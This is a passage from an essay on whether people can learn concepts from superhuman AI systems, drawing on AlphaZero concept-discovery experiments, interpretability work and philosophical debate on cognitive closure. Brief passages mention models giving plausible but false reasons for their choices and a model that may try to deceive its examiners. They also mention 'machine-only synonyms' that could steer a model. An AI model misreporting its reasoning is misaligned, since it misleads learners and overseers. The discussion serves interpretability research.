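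Researchers later did for chess what Filan had found missing in Go. Thomas McGrath and colleagues had reported in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they could find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people lack. They included both entirely new knowledge and new ways of combining existing knowledge, so they did not set out to separate new concepts from new weightings.

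The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, and the researchers used this process to find concepts.

1. The researchers take the continuation that AlphaZero rates best and another that it rates clearly worse.
2. They record the network's internal numbers at every position in both.
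3. They look for a direction v that gives the better continuation at least as high a score as the worse one at every step.
4. Among all such directions, they choose the one whose coordinates have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of the coordinates at zero.

If z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal numbers in the better and worse continuations, and t counts the steps, the problem is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

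where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. This is a *convex* optimisation problem, so a solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. In practice the better continuation has to win by some margin, because a direction made of zeros would otherwise pass.

Suppose the network had only three internal numbers instead of thousands. In one position, the better continuation gives (5, 2, 1) and the worse one (3, 2, 4). In another, the better one gives (4, 1, 6) and the worse one (2, 3, 5). Only the first number is higher in the better continuation both times. The direction (1, 0, 0) isolates that number, which may represent something both good plans have in common. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers look for a direction along which the better continuation has the lower value.

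To decide where in the network to search for concepts, the researchers compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, they needed 8,269 independent directions to describe AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. They took the difference as a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

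Most directions found in this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on chess's Elo scale, so it should score about 61% against the other. Because both versions came from late in training, the concepts that explain their disagreements are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late.

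The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used a much earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. In 50 rounds of training, students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

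However, students who had studied a concept also improved more on random positions, so the examples may have been better chess lessons in general, not only lessons in one concept.

To measure novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in human games, and then from the main directions in AlphaZero's. They kept the concept if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. This test measures what people play, which can differ from what they know. An idea may be missing from a grandmaster's games even though she understands it, because she rarely gets to use it or considers it too risky.

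The requirement for a suitable student removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 in every 1,000.

### What four grandmasters learned

The grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each saw 36 or 48 puzzles in all, apparently counting repeats. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions of the concepts, so they had to learn from solved examples, as Kuhn thought physics students do.

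| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal prints the last result as 7 out of 15, but the 6-percentage-point improvement it reports fits only 7 out of 16. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

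One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six in total. White then has the better position, but would be losing if Black's pawn had not advanced.

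In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit it isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to improve the position of one's pieces over the long term.

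The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three, and got worse on two.

### How much the chess result proves

With so few puzzles, luck could account for some of the improvement. The first grandmaster, who started with no correct answers, gained the most, which regression to the mean would also produce. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical chance variation in such an average) of 0.12. This standard error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight gains, three ties and two losses, give a standard error of at least 0.32. The p-value would then be at least about 0.02, but the overall improvement is probably still real.

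It is less clear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. When the researchers tested student networks, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions, but they describe no such comparison for people. Perhaps any 12 puzzles from AlphaZero's games would have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players look for hidden ideas anyway. To settle the question, researchers could give another group of strong players the same amount of practice on random AlphaZero positions.

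An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster might have found another move just as good, or one more likely to beat a human opponent. The score therefore measures how well people predict AlphaZero's moves, and is only a rough measure of how well they play.

The grandmasters applied what they had learned to new positions, which is part of understanding. But the experiment provides little evidence about intuition, because the hard puzzles required long analysis. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, 2023), an early version of the paper, called the work "an important first milestone". The journal article calls the human experiment a proof of concept, which is a fairer description.

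Most of what the grandmasters learned seems to be how to weigh familiar ideas differently. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less importance to the value of the pieces, and switches more easily between the two sides of the board, than human players do. They also found that the bishop-and-queen concept is linked to the familiar concepts of controlling space and recapturing pieces. The grandmasters already knew about sacrifices, provoked weaknesses and exposed kings, and may only have learned to combine them differently.

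Schut and colleagues reply that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because words refer to ideas that people already have, so a truly new concept may need a new name. They are right that a familiar-sounding description proves little. A better test would be whether a player who knows all the familiar ideas, and has learned the new weights to give them, can predict AlphaZero's choices as well as someone who studied the examples. If she can't, the person who studied the examples learned something more from them.

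### Eyes and knots

Eye doctors have learned to see differences between men's and women's retinas that they had never noticed. A neural network can tell the two apart in a photograph, which eye doctors could not do. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues studied pictures showing which parts of the images influenced such a network's answers, and listed 14 differences that might explain its success. They tested these on two further sets of images, and five held up. For example, men's retinas tended to have longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic nerve.

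They then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. The doctors did no better than chance before the lesson and much better afterwards. Like the one-page guide to sexing chicks, the lesson showed the doctors where to look. The features were ordinary anatomy, so the doctors learned what familiar concepts can indicate rather than learning new concepts.

This method would miss a feature that the researchers had no words for, because they looked at the pictures themselves and wrote their guesses in human terms. Nine of the 14 guesses failed at some stage, and the network may also rely on something that none of the 14 described.

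Mathematicians have come closer to gaining a new concept. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Alex Davies and colleagues studied knots, which mathematicians can describe in two very different ways. One uses algebra and includes a whole number called the signature. The other uses measurements of the space around the knot, which for most knots has a hyperbolic geometry. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It succeeded much more often than chance, so the two descriptions had to be connected in a way nobody had noticed.

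They then measured how strongly each input affected the prediction and found three that mattered most. The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby combined these into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, and guessed a formula connecting it with the signature. Their first guess had exceptions, but they proved a corrected version.

The natural slope is a new concept for people, although they can define it using concepts they already had, as they can define density using weight and volume. The network may not contain the concept at all. The mathematicians used the network to learn which measurements to examine, then invented the concept and found the proof. People can therefore gain a new concept with a model's help without extracting it from the model.

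### A model that teaches

AlphaZero could show the grandmasters its moves but could not answer their questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see the program's replies, so they can find out why their ideas fail. Kim and colleagues propose going further with language models. In what they call *agentic interpretability*, a model would help a learner understand it through a long conversation, offering explanations without waiting for questions and keeping track of what she knows and where she is confused.

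A fluent explanation may misdescribe how a model chose its move. Dharna and colleagues note that models can now give reasons for their moves in English, but they call it an open question whether people can trust the reasoning that models write out. If a model gave plausible but false reasons for a good move, a student would misunderstand why the move works, and she might not notice until she met a position in which the difference mattered.

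Kim and colleagues accept that their method is a poor way to check a model that may be trying to deceive people, and they prefer to examine such a model's internals directly. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while researchers change its internal numbers. If the model's account of itself doesn't match those changes, the researchers have found a mistake or a lie.

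It is also hard to test whether such teaching works. The learner's answers shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat the experiment or change one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for the human learners. But teaching a concept to a network doesn't guarantee that people can learn it. All 13 of the AlphaZero chess concepts had passed a test of whether a student network could learn them, but the grandmasters failed to improve on five.

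Their examples of agentic interpretability are hypothetical. Researchers could test one by reusing the unseen puzzles from the AlphaZero study. They could compare players who had talked to a tutor with players who had spent the same time studying solutions.

### New words for machine concepts

A tutor also needs a way to refer to a concept that has no name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for such concepts. One example, from Kim and colleagues, is a word for what a machine treats as a "good" answer, which may differ from what people mean by good.

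To teach a language model a new word, researchers add the word to its vocabulary with its own list of numbers. They train only these numbers, using examples of the concept, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested one word that controls the length of the model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both worked, which shows that a model can use a new word. But people already understand length and variety, so the tests are not yet evidence that a person can learn a machine concept from such a word.

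For the human learner, the word would start as a placeholder in Carey's sense, like "five" to a child who can only recite it. A chess player could begin with super_chess_37 without knowing what it means, then ask the tutor which positions it applies to and how it differs from an ordinary sacrifice. But the child is helped by the order of the number words. A single invented word has no such structure, so the player would probably need several related words or many examples.

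In later experiments, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in plain English. They tested each explanation by giving it to the model in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed even though they contained words that seemed unrelated to the concept to a human reader. The researchers called these machine-only synonyms. Someone could memorise one and use it to get the model to do what she wanted without understanding what the new word meant.

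## Whether some concepts lie beyond any human mind

The grandmasters may have needed only more puzzles or a better explanation to learn the rest of AlphaZero's concepts. But several philosophers think some concepts are out of reach for every human, however good the teaching. If superhuman systems use concepts like that, no notation or tutor will help people learn them.

### The argument from biology

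The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if minds of that type cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

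In cognitive closure, the obstacle to understanding is in the thinker, and it is permanent and complete. People can't find out some things for other reasons. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but that any other intelligent being in our place would have the same trouble.

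Jerry Fodor, who also doubted that people can learn basic new concepts, had earlier called much the same idea *epistemic boundedness*. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which people can solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which they can't. Their shared argument is roughly as follows.

1. The human mind has a particular structure, which it owes to evolution.
2. A mind with a particular structure can form only some of the possible concepts.
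3. To grasp some truths about the world, people would need concepts outside that range.
4. Some truths are therefore closed to people.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise. Fodor remarked that only things like bricks have no such structure, and bricks don't learn.

Chomsky (2014) argues for the second premise in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* by comparing minds with bodies. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however long they train. Chomsky considers it a truism that human minds have limits too. But people acquire many of their concepts after birth, from other people and from symbols, so the range of concepts they can form may be much less fixed than the number of their limbs.

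The third premise doesn't follow from the second. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) imagines one creature that locates points by coordinates and another that divides space into smaller and smaller frames. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can locate every point just as precisely. People might likewise lack an alien's concepts and still be able to describe everything the alien can describe.

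This isn't guaranteed, however. Someone whose only number words are "one", "two" and "many" can talk about a flock of 15 sheep, but can't say that there are 15. Vlerick accepts that people may be unable to grasp some truths, and denies only that this follows from the biology.

McGinn later tried to identify what people can't grasp. He proposed that people understand things by dividing them into parts and finding the rules for how the parts combine, as they do with particles in physics and words in grammar. He thinks consciousness doesn't divide up this way. If he is right about how people think, they might also be unable to grasp an AI model's concept that makes sense only as a whole. Vlerick replies that economics and epidemiology don't seem to fit this pattern, and that new tools can change how people reason. For example, Kant had argued that the mind can conceive of space and time only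 as independent and absolute, yet Einstein used mathematics to develop a theory in which they are neither.

### Monkeys and nine-year-olds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that electrons never puzzle a monkey, because it can't understand the questions about them, let alone the answers. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, so comparing them with monkeys may be misleading.

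But a mind may be able to ask a question that it can't answer. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, but it might notice that ice melts and wonder why. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of Go can ask what the best move in a position is, even if she can't understand the reasons for that move.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel made a comparison that avoids Dennett's objection. He wrote that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. They can still talk and ask what light is. Nagel suggested that a whole species could be like this, with nobody who understood more. Humans may be such a species, and other beings might understand things we never could.

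Nagel compares humans to people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can't understand Maxwell's equations even though they live among others who do. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on a good tutor, but it doesn't show that ordinary adults are in the same position. Ordinary adults can invent new notation and teach it to one another, which may matter more than the difference between a mental age of nine and one of twenty.

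### A theory its author found absurd

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two kinds of closure. In *representational closure*, people can't produce a true theory of something. In *psychological closure*, they can't intuitively grasp the true theory, even if they have it. McGinn claims that consciousness is representationally closed to humans. But he supports this by describing how baffling consciousness is, which Vlerick and Boudry argue is evidence only of psychological closure.

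Newton's theory of gravity is an example of a true theory that people could produce but not accept intuitively. Scientists of his time thought they understood a process only if they could explain it by bodies pushing on one another, like the gears in a clock. Newton's law instead has two bodies attract each other across empty space with the force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r the distance between them and G a constant.

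The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. Its acceleration towards the Earth should therefore be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than that of a falling apple:

9.8 / 3,600 ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared

We can also work out the acceleration from the moon's orbit, which has a radius of about 384,000 kilometres and takes T = 27.3 days:

4π²r / T² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared

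Newton could explain why the two figures agree and predict how the force would change with distance. Yet he called this pull across empty space "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. If understanding means being able to explain and predict, he understood gravity, but he never found it intuitively acceptable.

Later physicists stopped worrying about how gravity could act at a distance. Chomsky quotes the 19th-century historian Friedrich Lange, who observed that people had grown so used to such forces that they no longer saw any difficulty. In Chomsky's view, scientists had lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making theories about it intelligible. But people who get used to an idea may stop looking for what is missing from it. Newton's discomfort was partly justified, because in Einstein's general theory of relativity, gravity's effects spread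 at the speed of light, not instantly.

Vlerick and Boudry's distinction is encouraging for science, because people can discover true theories without finding them satisfying. It is less encouraging for microscope AI, because researchers might extract an accurate description of a machine concept that nobody can use to explain anything. They would then have the representation without even Newton's level of understanding.

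### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects cognitive closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* connects this claim with Alan Turing's work. In 1936, Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation, given the right instructions and enough time and storage. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same, one step at a time.

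A simple argument from computing to understanding would be:

1. A superhuman system uses its concepts by carrying out computations.
2. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, given enough time.
3. She can therefore carry out every step the system takes when it uses a concept.
4. She can therefore have the concept.

The first three steps are sound if we ignore how long the work would take. Suppose she calculates by hand how an image network with 6.8 million parameters classifies one photograph. At ten seconds per multiplication, using each parameter only once, she would need more than two years of nonstop work. Real image networks use most of their parameters many times, so she would need far longer. She would then write down "beagle", but she might never discover that the network had relied on the dog's long ears.

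Step 4 doesn't follow, because carrying out the steps isn't the same as having the concept. For example, a maze might have junctions numbered from 2, where the correct route goes left at prime numbers and right at all others. A visitor gets a card with instructions to divide each junction's number by every smaller number from 2 upwards, then turn right if any division leaves no remainder and left otherwise. She can get through the maze without a mistake even if she doesn't know what a prime number is.

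If she understood primes, she could shorten the procedure. At junction 91, for example, she would need to try only numbers up to 9, because if 91 is the product of two smaller numbers, one of them must be less than the square root of 91, about 9.5. She would soon find that 91 is 7 × 13. She can use the concept by following the card, but the card doesn't explain why she can stop at 9.

A better argument, from Deutsch, is that understanding is a computation that brains perform, so a universal brain can perform it. A superior mind could have more speed and memory than ours, but people can use computers to get more of both.

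However, a universal computer can run a program only if someone can load it. A locked games console contains a universal computer, but its owner can install only approved games. Similarly, people can't load a concept straight into their brains but have to learn it, and McGinn's definition is about what a mind can learn.

Deutsch argues that people learn by guessing explanations and criticising them, as Fourmilab's review of his book describes, and that nothing limits what they can eventually guess. Chomsky objects that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. People could likewise go on finding better explanations for ever and still never reach others.

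Some limits apply to every computer. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A superhuman AI system can't do this either, so such limits are no evidence that it has concepts that people can't grasp.

### How much one person can hold in mind

Writing things down only partly makes up for the limits of *working memory*, which holds what someone is thinking about at the moment. A common estimate is that it has room for only about four unfamiliar items. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) asked 30 academics to interpret graphs in which several factors interact, such as when a drug helps older patients more than younger ones and the size of that difference depends on sex. Participants did worse with four interacting factors than with three, and no better than chance with five.

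People partly get around this limit by *chunking*, or treating several items as one. Someone who has learned density can think of it as a single property, without considering weight and volume separately. A chess player sees a fork as one pattern instead of three pieces. A concept with many parts may therefore be learnable if people can learn the parts in small groups.

Some rules can be stated only as a list of the answers in every case. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰, or more than a billion, possible cases. If the answer in each case were unrelated to the others, people would have to list them all. But no AI model could learn such a rule from a few million examples either, because those examples wouldn't help it predict the answers in the remaining cases. So if a model succeeds on new cases, there must be some pattern for people to find.

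That pattern might still take too long to learn. If Olah's readable version of a network ran to thirty million lines of code, reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 14 years. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) expect the limits of knowledge to be like this, slowing progress like a swamp rather than stopping it like a wall. Progress too slow to finish in one working life may be as bad for the learner as a hard limit.

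### Tools and teams

Boudry and colleagues object that arguments for concepts beyond any human mind usually consider one person thinking without help. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans would never understand curved space. Human brains have changed little since then, but people came to understand it by inventing mathematics and pooling their knowledge. McGinn compared our mental limits to our inability to fly, and Vlerick replied that people do fly, with the help of aeroplanes.

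Not every tool extends a person's understanding, though. Algebra lets people follow arguments they couldn't follow in words, and they still do the reasoning themselves. A driver who uses satellite navigation gets the route but learns no more about the city. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns which things are red by asking his wife. He can pick out red objects, but Vlerick doesn't think he has gained a new concept.

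If a person could use any tool when we judged what she understood, anyone with a chess program on her phone would already have a superhuman understanding of chess. A fairer test would allow her paper, books and ordinary software, but not the superhuman system. If she could still explain the system's concept and apply it to new positions, she would understand it herself.

Other people can also extend a person's reach. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists discovered in 2012, had 5,154 authors. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail of that discovery, but that the scientific community does. Philosophers call this *distributed cognition*.

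A group can grasp a concept at the same levels as a person can. Suppose one worker weighs objects, another measures their volume and a third divides weight by volume. They can use the result to predict which solid objects will float, so the group has working use of density. If none of them can explain why a hollow steel ship floats, the group doesn't understand density. The physicists are better off, because they can question one another, combine the answers and predict what a new experiment should show. That seems enough to count as human understanding, even though no one person has all of it.

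But groups can fail when their members' knowledge has to be combined. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another team read the figures as newton-seconds. Each team understood its own work. A group that divided a machine concept among specialists would need somebody who could notice such a mismatch. The group would also be too slow for tasks that need intuition, such as choosing a chess move with two minutes left.

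### What could count as evidence of closure

To prove that people can never grasp a concept, someone would have to show that no possible tool, notation or division of labour could help them learn it. Vlerick points out that nobody can list the tools of the future, just as Aristotle couldn't have imagined the ones Einstein used. McGinn himself calls a long failure to understand something "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He cites John Locke, who thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us and now looks wrong.

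Boudry and colleagues add that McGinn would need to know a great deal about consciousness to be sure that people can't understand it. They conclude that the burden of proof is on those who claim that a particular problem is closed to human minds. That is reasonable, but the claim that people can learn every machine concept is equally sweeping. An essay published by Edge notes that if the human intellect has limits, we can never know how much lies beyond them.

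Chomsky hopes that experiments on how people form concepts will gradually reveal the limits of human understanding. Superhuman systems could make such experiments more informative. When people fail to explain consciousness, nobody can tell whether the answer is beyond them or hasn't occurred to anyone yet. With a superhuman Go program, the skill already exists, so researchers can test whether people have acquired it.

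Suppose researchers extracted a concept from such a program, and other networks learned it quickly from examples. If strong players then studied it for decades, with many kinds of notation and teaching, and still couldn't apply it to new positions, closure would become a more likely explanation. It still wouldn't be certain, because a new notation might let a player learn the concept, and one such player would be enough to prove that it had never been closed to people.

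## Whether the precedent is fair, premise by premise

Nobody has yet spent decades trying to learn a machine concept, so the hope that people can learn one rests mostly on precedent. The argument from precedent assumes that the old scientific concepts were outside people's intuition, that people came to grasp them, that the same methods would work again, and that machine concepts are similar enough to the old ones.

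Some people make the argument explicitly. *Koan*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asks how explorers could work out what an alien computer is doing from the patterns in its memory. *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* answers that people have already done this, because physics is the alien computer. Waves, particles, time and space all turned out to be unlike what people had imagined, but physicists worked out the rules, mostly by tinkering with theories that did not yet make sense.

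The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz argues in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) that machines understand data differently from people, and that some of their concepts may never be understandable to us. He writes that we don't expect to "teach calculus to a cat", so we shouldn't expect machines to be able to explain things to us.

### Alien or only unfamiliar

Quantum mechanics best supports the first premise, because the CHSH results contradict assumptions about cause and effect that people apply to everything. But people can still form some concepts that contradict their intuition.

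In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish ideas that people were unlikely to think of, but understand once they hear them, from *xeno-representations*, which are distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. A mermaid is not a xeno-representation, since anyone who knows about women and fish can combine the two. But a language model may represent love and a theorem of mathematical logic as points in the same space, and nobody can say what the point halfway between them would mean. Pierucci and colleagues add that such a point matters only if the model uses it.

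In hindsight, the historical concepts look merely unfamiliar by this standard, since people did come to understand them. But in 1545 nobody could say what operation, done twice, turns a number into its negative, and the question seemed to have no answer until Wessel described the quarter-turn in 1797.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts the distinction in terms of sets. C_M contains the concepts a machine understands, and C_H contains those a person understands. Some concepts in C_M but not in C_H can move into C_H with effort and good explanations. *Alien concepts* are those that no effort or translation can bring into C_H. The paper conjectures that few or no important concepts are alien, but offers no argument for this.

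"Alien" is more useful as a measure of how far a concept lay from what people could already express than as a label for concepts people can never learn. Under the second definition, nothing in the history of science was alien, and no success could ever count as a precedent. Complex numbers and hyperbolic geometry were closer to existing concepts than they seemed, because Hamilton defined complex numbers as pairs of real numbers and the Poincaré disk represents hyperbolic geometry within Euclid's. Quantum mechanics was further away, because physicists can define amplitudes mathematically but still disagree about what they describe.

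Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that people will run out of descriptions. People can put all finite descriptions in one endless list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can cover every way of dividing an infinite set of states into two groups, so some divisions have no description. This is correct, but it applies equally to the positions of a pendulum, and physicists describe pendulums very well. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these divisions are irrelevant to the model, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people can't describe.

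### Who reached which grade

Nobody seems to have counted how many people have working use, understanding or intuition of each concept. The evidence allows only a rough picture:

| Concept | Working use | Understanding | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative numbers | Most people who went to school | Many adults, though few can explain the sign rule | Good for order and size |
| Imaginary numbers | Science students and engineers | Mathematicians and many engineers | Hardly tested |
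| Hyperbolic geometry | Mathematics students | Mathematicians | Little evidence |
| Four or more dimensions | Statisticians and engineers | People who can argue from averages or slices | A few people, in four dimensions |
| Statistics | Researchers in many fields | Probably a minority of them | Patchy, better after training |
| Quantum mechanics | Physicists and many engineers | Skilled physicists, who disagree about its meaning | Hardly tested |

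So the second premise holds for practical use, which is often all people need. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over 70 years, although scientists still don't fully know how it works.

If the premise is about understanding, it is true of only a small share of the people who use the concepts. That may be enough if understanding can belong to a community, as *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) also maintains. A patient doesn't need to understand Bayes' rule if her doctor does. Similarly, a few dozen people who understood a model's concepts could audit it for everyone else.

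But a community can lose its understanding. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The libraries would be intact, but nobody would know how to use them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears a similar result if AI proves theorems so well that young people no longer spend years becoming experts. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product.

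Past learners had a strong incentive that future ones may lack. Physicists in the 1950s learned quantum mechanics because nobody else could do the calculations. If a superhuman system does the work, people may not bother to learn its concepts, even if they could. Gowers suggests giving most of the credit for an AI proof to whoever understands it and explains it to others, which would partly restore the incentive.

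### Concepts that nobody learned

Placeholders, worked problems, good notation and apprenticeship have helped people learn very different subjects, from counting to quantum theory. This is the best reason to accept the third premise, that these methods should work again. But this reasoning suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded.

A history of the concepts people mastered would contain only successes, whether people can learn nine in ten of the concepts that would be useful to them or only one in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under both assumptions gives no reason to prefer either.

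The bias is weaker than it first appears. A concept can fail because nobody ever thinks of it, which leaves no trace, or because somebody thinks of it and nobody else can follow, which would usually leave a puzzling book or a method that nobody used after its inventor died. Only the second kind of failure matters for learning from a model, since the model has already learned its concepts.

*Quo Vadis?* (2026) mentions premature discoveries, which people ignored or misunderstood because they didn't fit the ideas of the time. For example, Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but they had little influence until other scientists rediscovered them in 1900. However, historians can recognise a discovery as premature only after someone has understood it, so a correct idea that nobody ever understood would look like nonsense.

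Teaching experiments are better evidence, because researchers choose what to teach before they know whether people will learn it, and they report failures too. One page of drawings improved chick sexing, and a two-hour course taught people to turn percentages into counts. Refutation texts and a seven-minute science tutorial had mixed results. But in each case, other people had already mastered the material.

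Experiments on AI models can introduce the same bias. The grandmasters saw only the few AlphaZero concepts that had passed a test of teachability. Pierucci and colleagues describe a similar problem in interpretability research, where most methods look in the model for a concept that people can already name, such as refusal or sentiment. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, but that may be because they have mainly looked for familiar ones.

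### When no human had the idea first

The fourth premise faces an objection that doesn't apply to the others. Bombelli, Lobachevsky and Heisenberg were human, so at least one person had grasped each of their ideas before anyone tried to teach it. There is no guarantee that anyone can grasp a concept developed by an AI model. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics that they can pass on to one another but can't explain to people. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns of theories that predict correctly but that scientists can't argue about or extend, and whose limits they can't foresee.

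Mario Krenn and colleagues are more hopeful. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), they say machines could suggest ideas that human scientists then understand and generalise. According to Schwartz, they also hold that if a machine understands something, it should be able to explain it to a person, much as people say that you don't understand an idea until you can explain it to a child. Schwartz replies that a Nobel laureate and a child have the same mental capacity in evolutionary terms, whereas a machine and a person may not.

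He is right that explaining something to a child is a poor comparison, but his own comparison with a cat has a weakness too. He puts a cat's brain at about 10 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and a human's at about 100 trillion, but a cat also has no language, writing or mathematics. People can already use symbols to build concepts they weren't born with, so a machine's greater computing power doesn't put them in the cat's position.

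Another reply comes from physics. No human designed the behaviour of electrons, and physicists had no teacher and no access to any concepts that might underlie it, so they invented concepts that fitted the measurements. People could do the same with a model, as the mathematicians did when they invented the natural slope to explain what a network had found about knots. They would then learn what the model has learned, but not necessarily the concept it uses.

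Readers of *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* suggested that physics may be an unusually easy case because physicists can collect almost unlimited data and readily test their theories. Physics is also *compositional*, meaning that people who understand the parts can usually work out the whole. This often fails in biology, where scientists understand single neurons far better than groups of them.

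One participant in the discussion replied that AI models provide even more data and easier tests than physics does. Researchers can run a network a million times and change any number inside it. But the participant conceded that models are messier and less suited to elegant mathematics, and did not address compositionality. If networks are more like brains than like atoms, the success of physics is a weak precedent.

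A learner would also have to decide which of a machine's surprising judgements to trust, because a strange concept that they work hard to understand may be a mistake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes in the same field.

### A few rules or a thousand cues

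Most of the historical concepts are *compact*, meaning that a few rules have many consequences. Complex arithmetic adds the rule *i*² = −1 to ordinary arithmetic, and hyperbolic geometry replaces one of Euclid's postulates. A student can learn such rules in an hour and spend years exploring their consequences.

A network's success may instead depend on thousands of weak cues. Suppose a model decides whether an X-ray shows a disease by a majority vote among cues that are each right 55% of the time and whose errors are independent.

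| Number of cues | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A doctor who learned eleven of the cues would do only a little better than if she had learned one. She could understand how voting works and still be unable to predict the model's answer for a particular patient.

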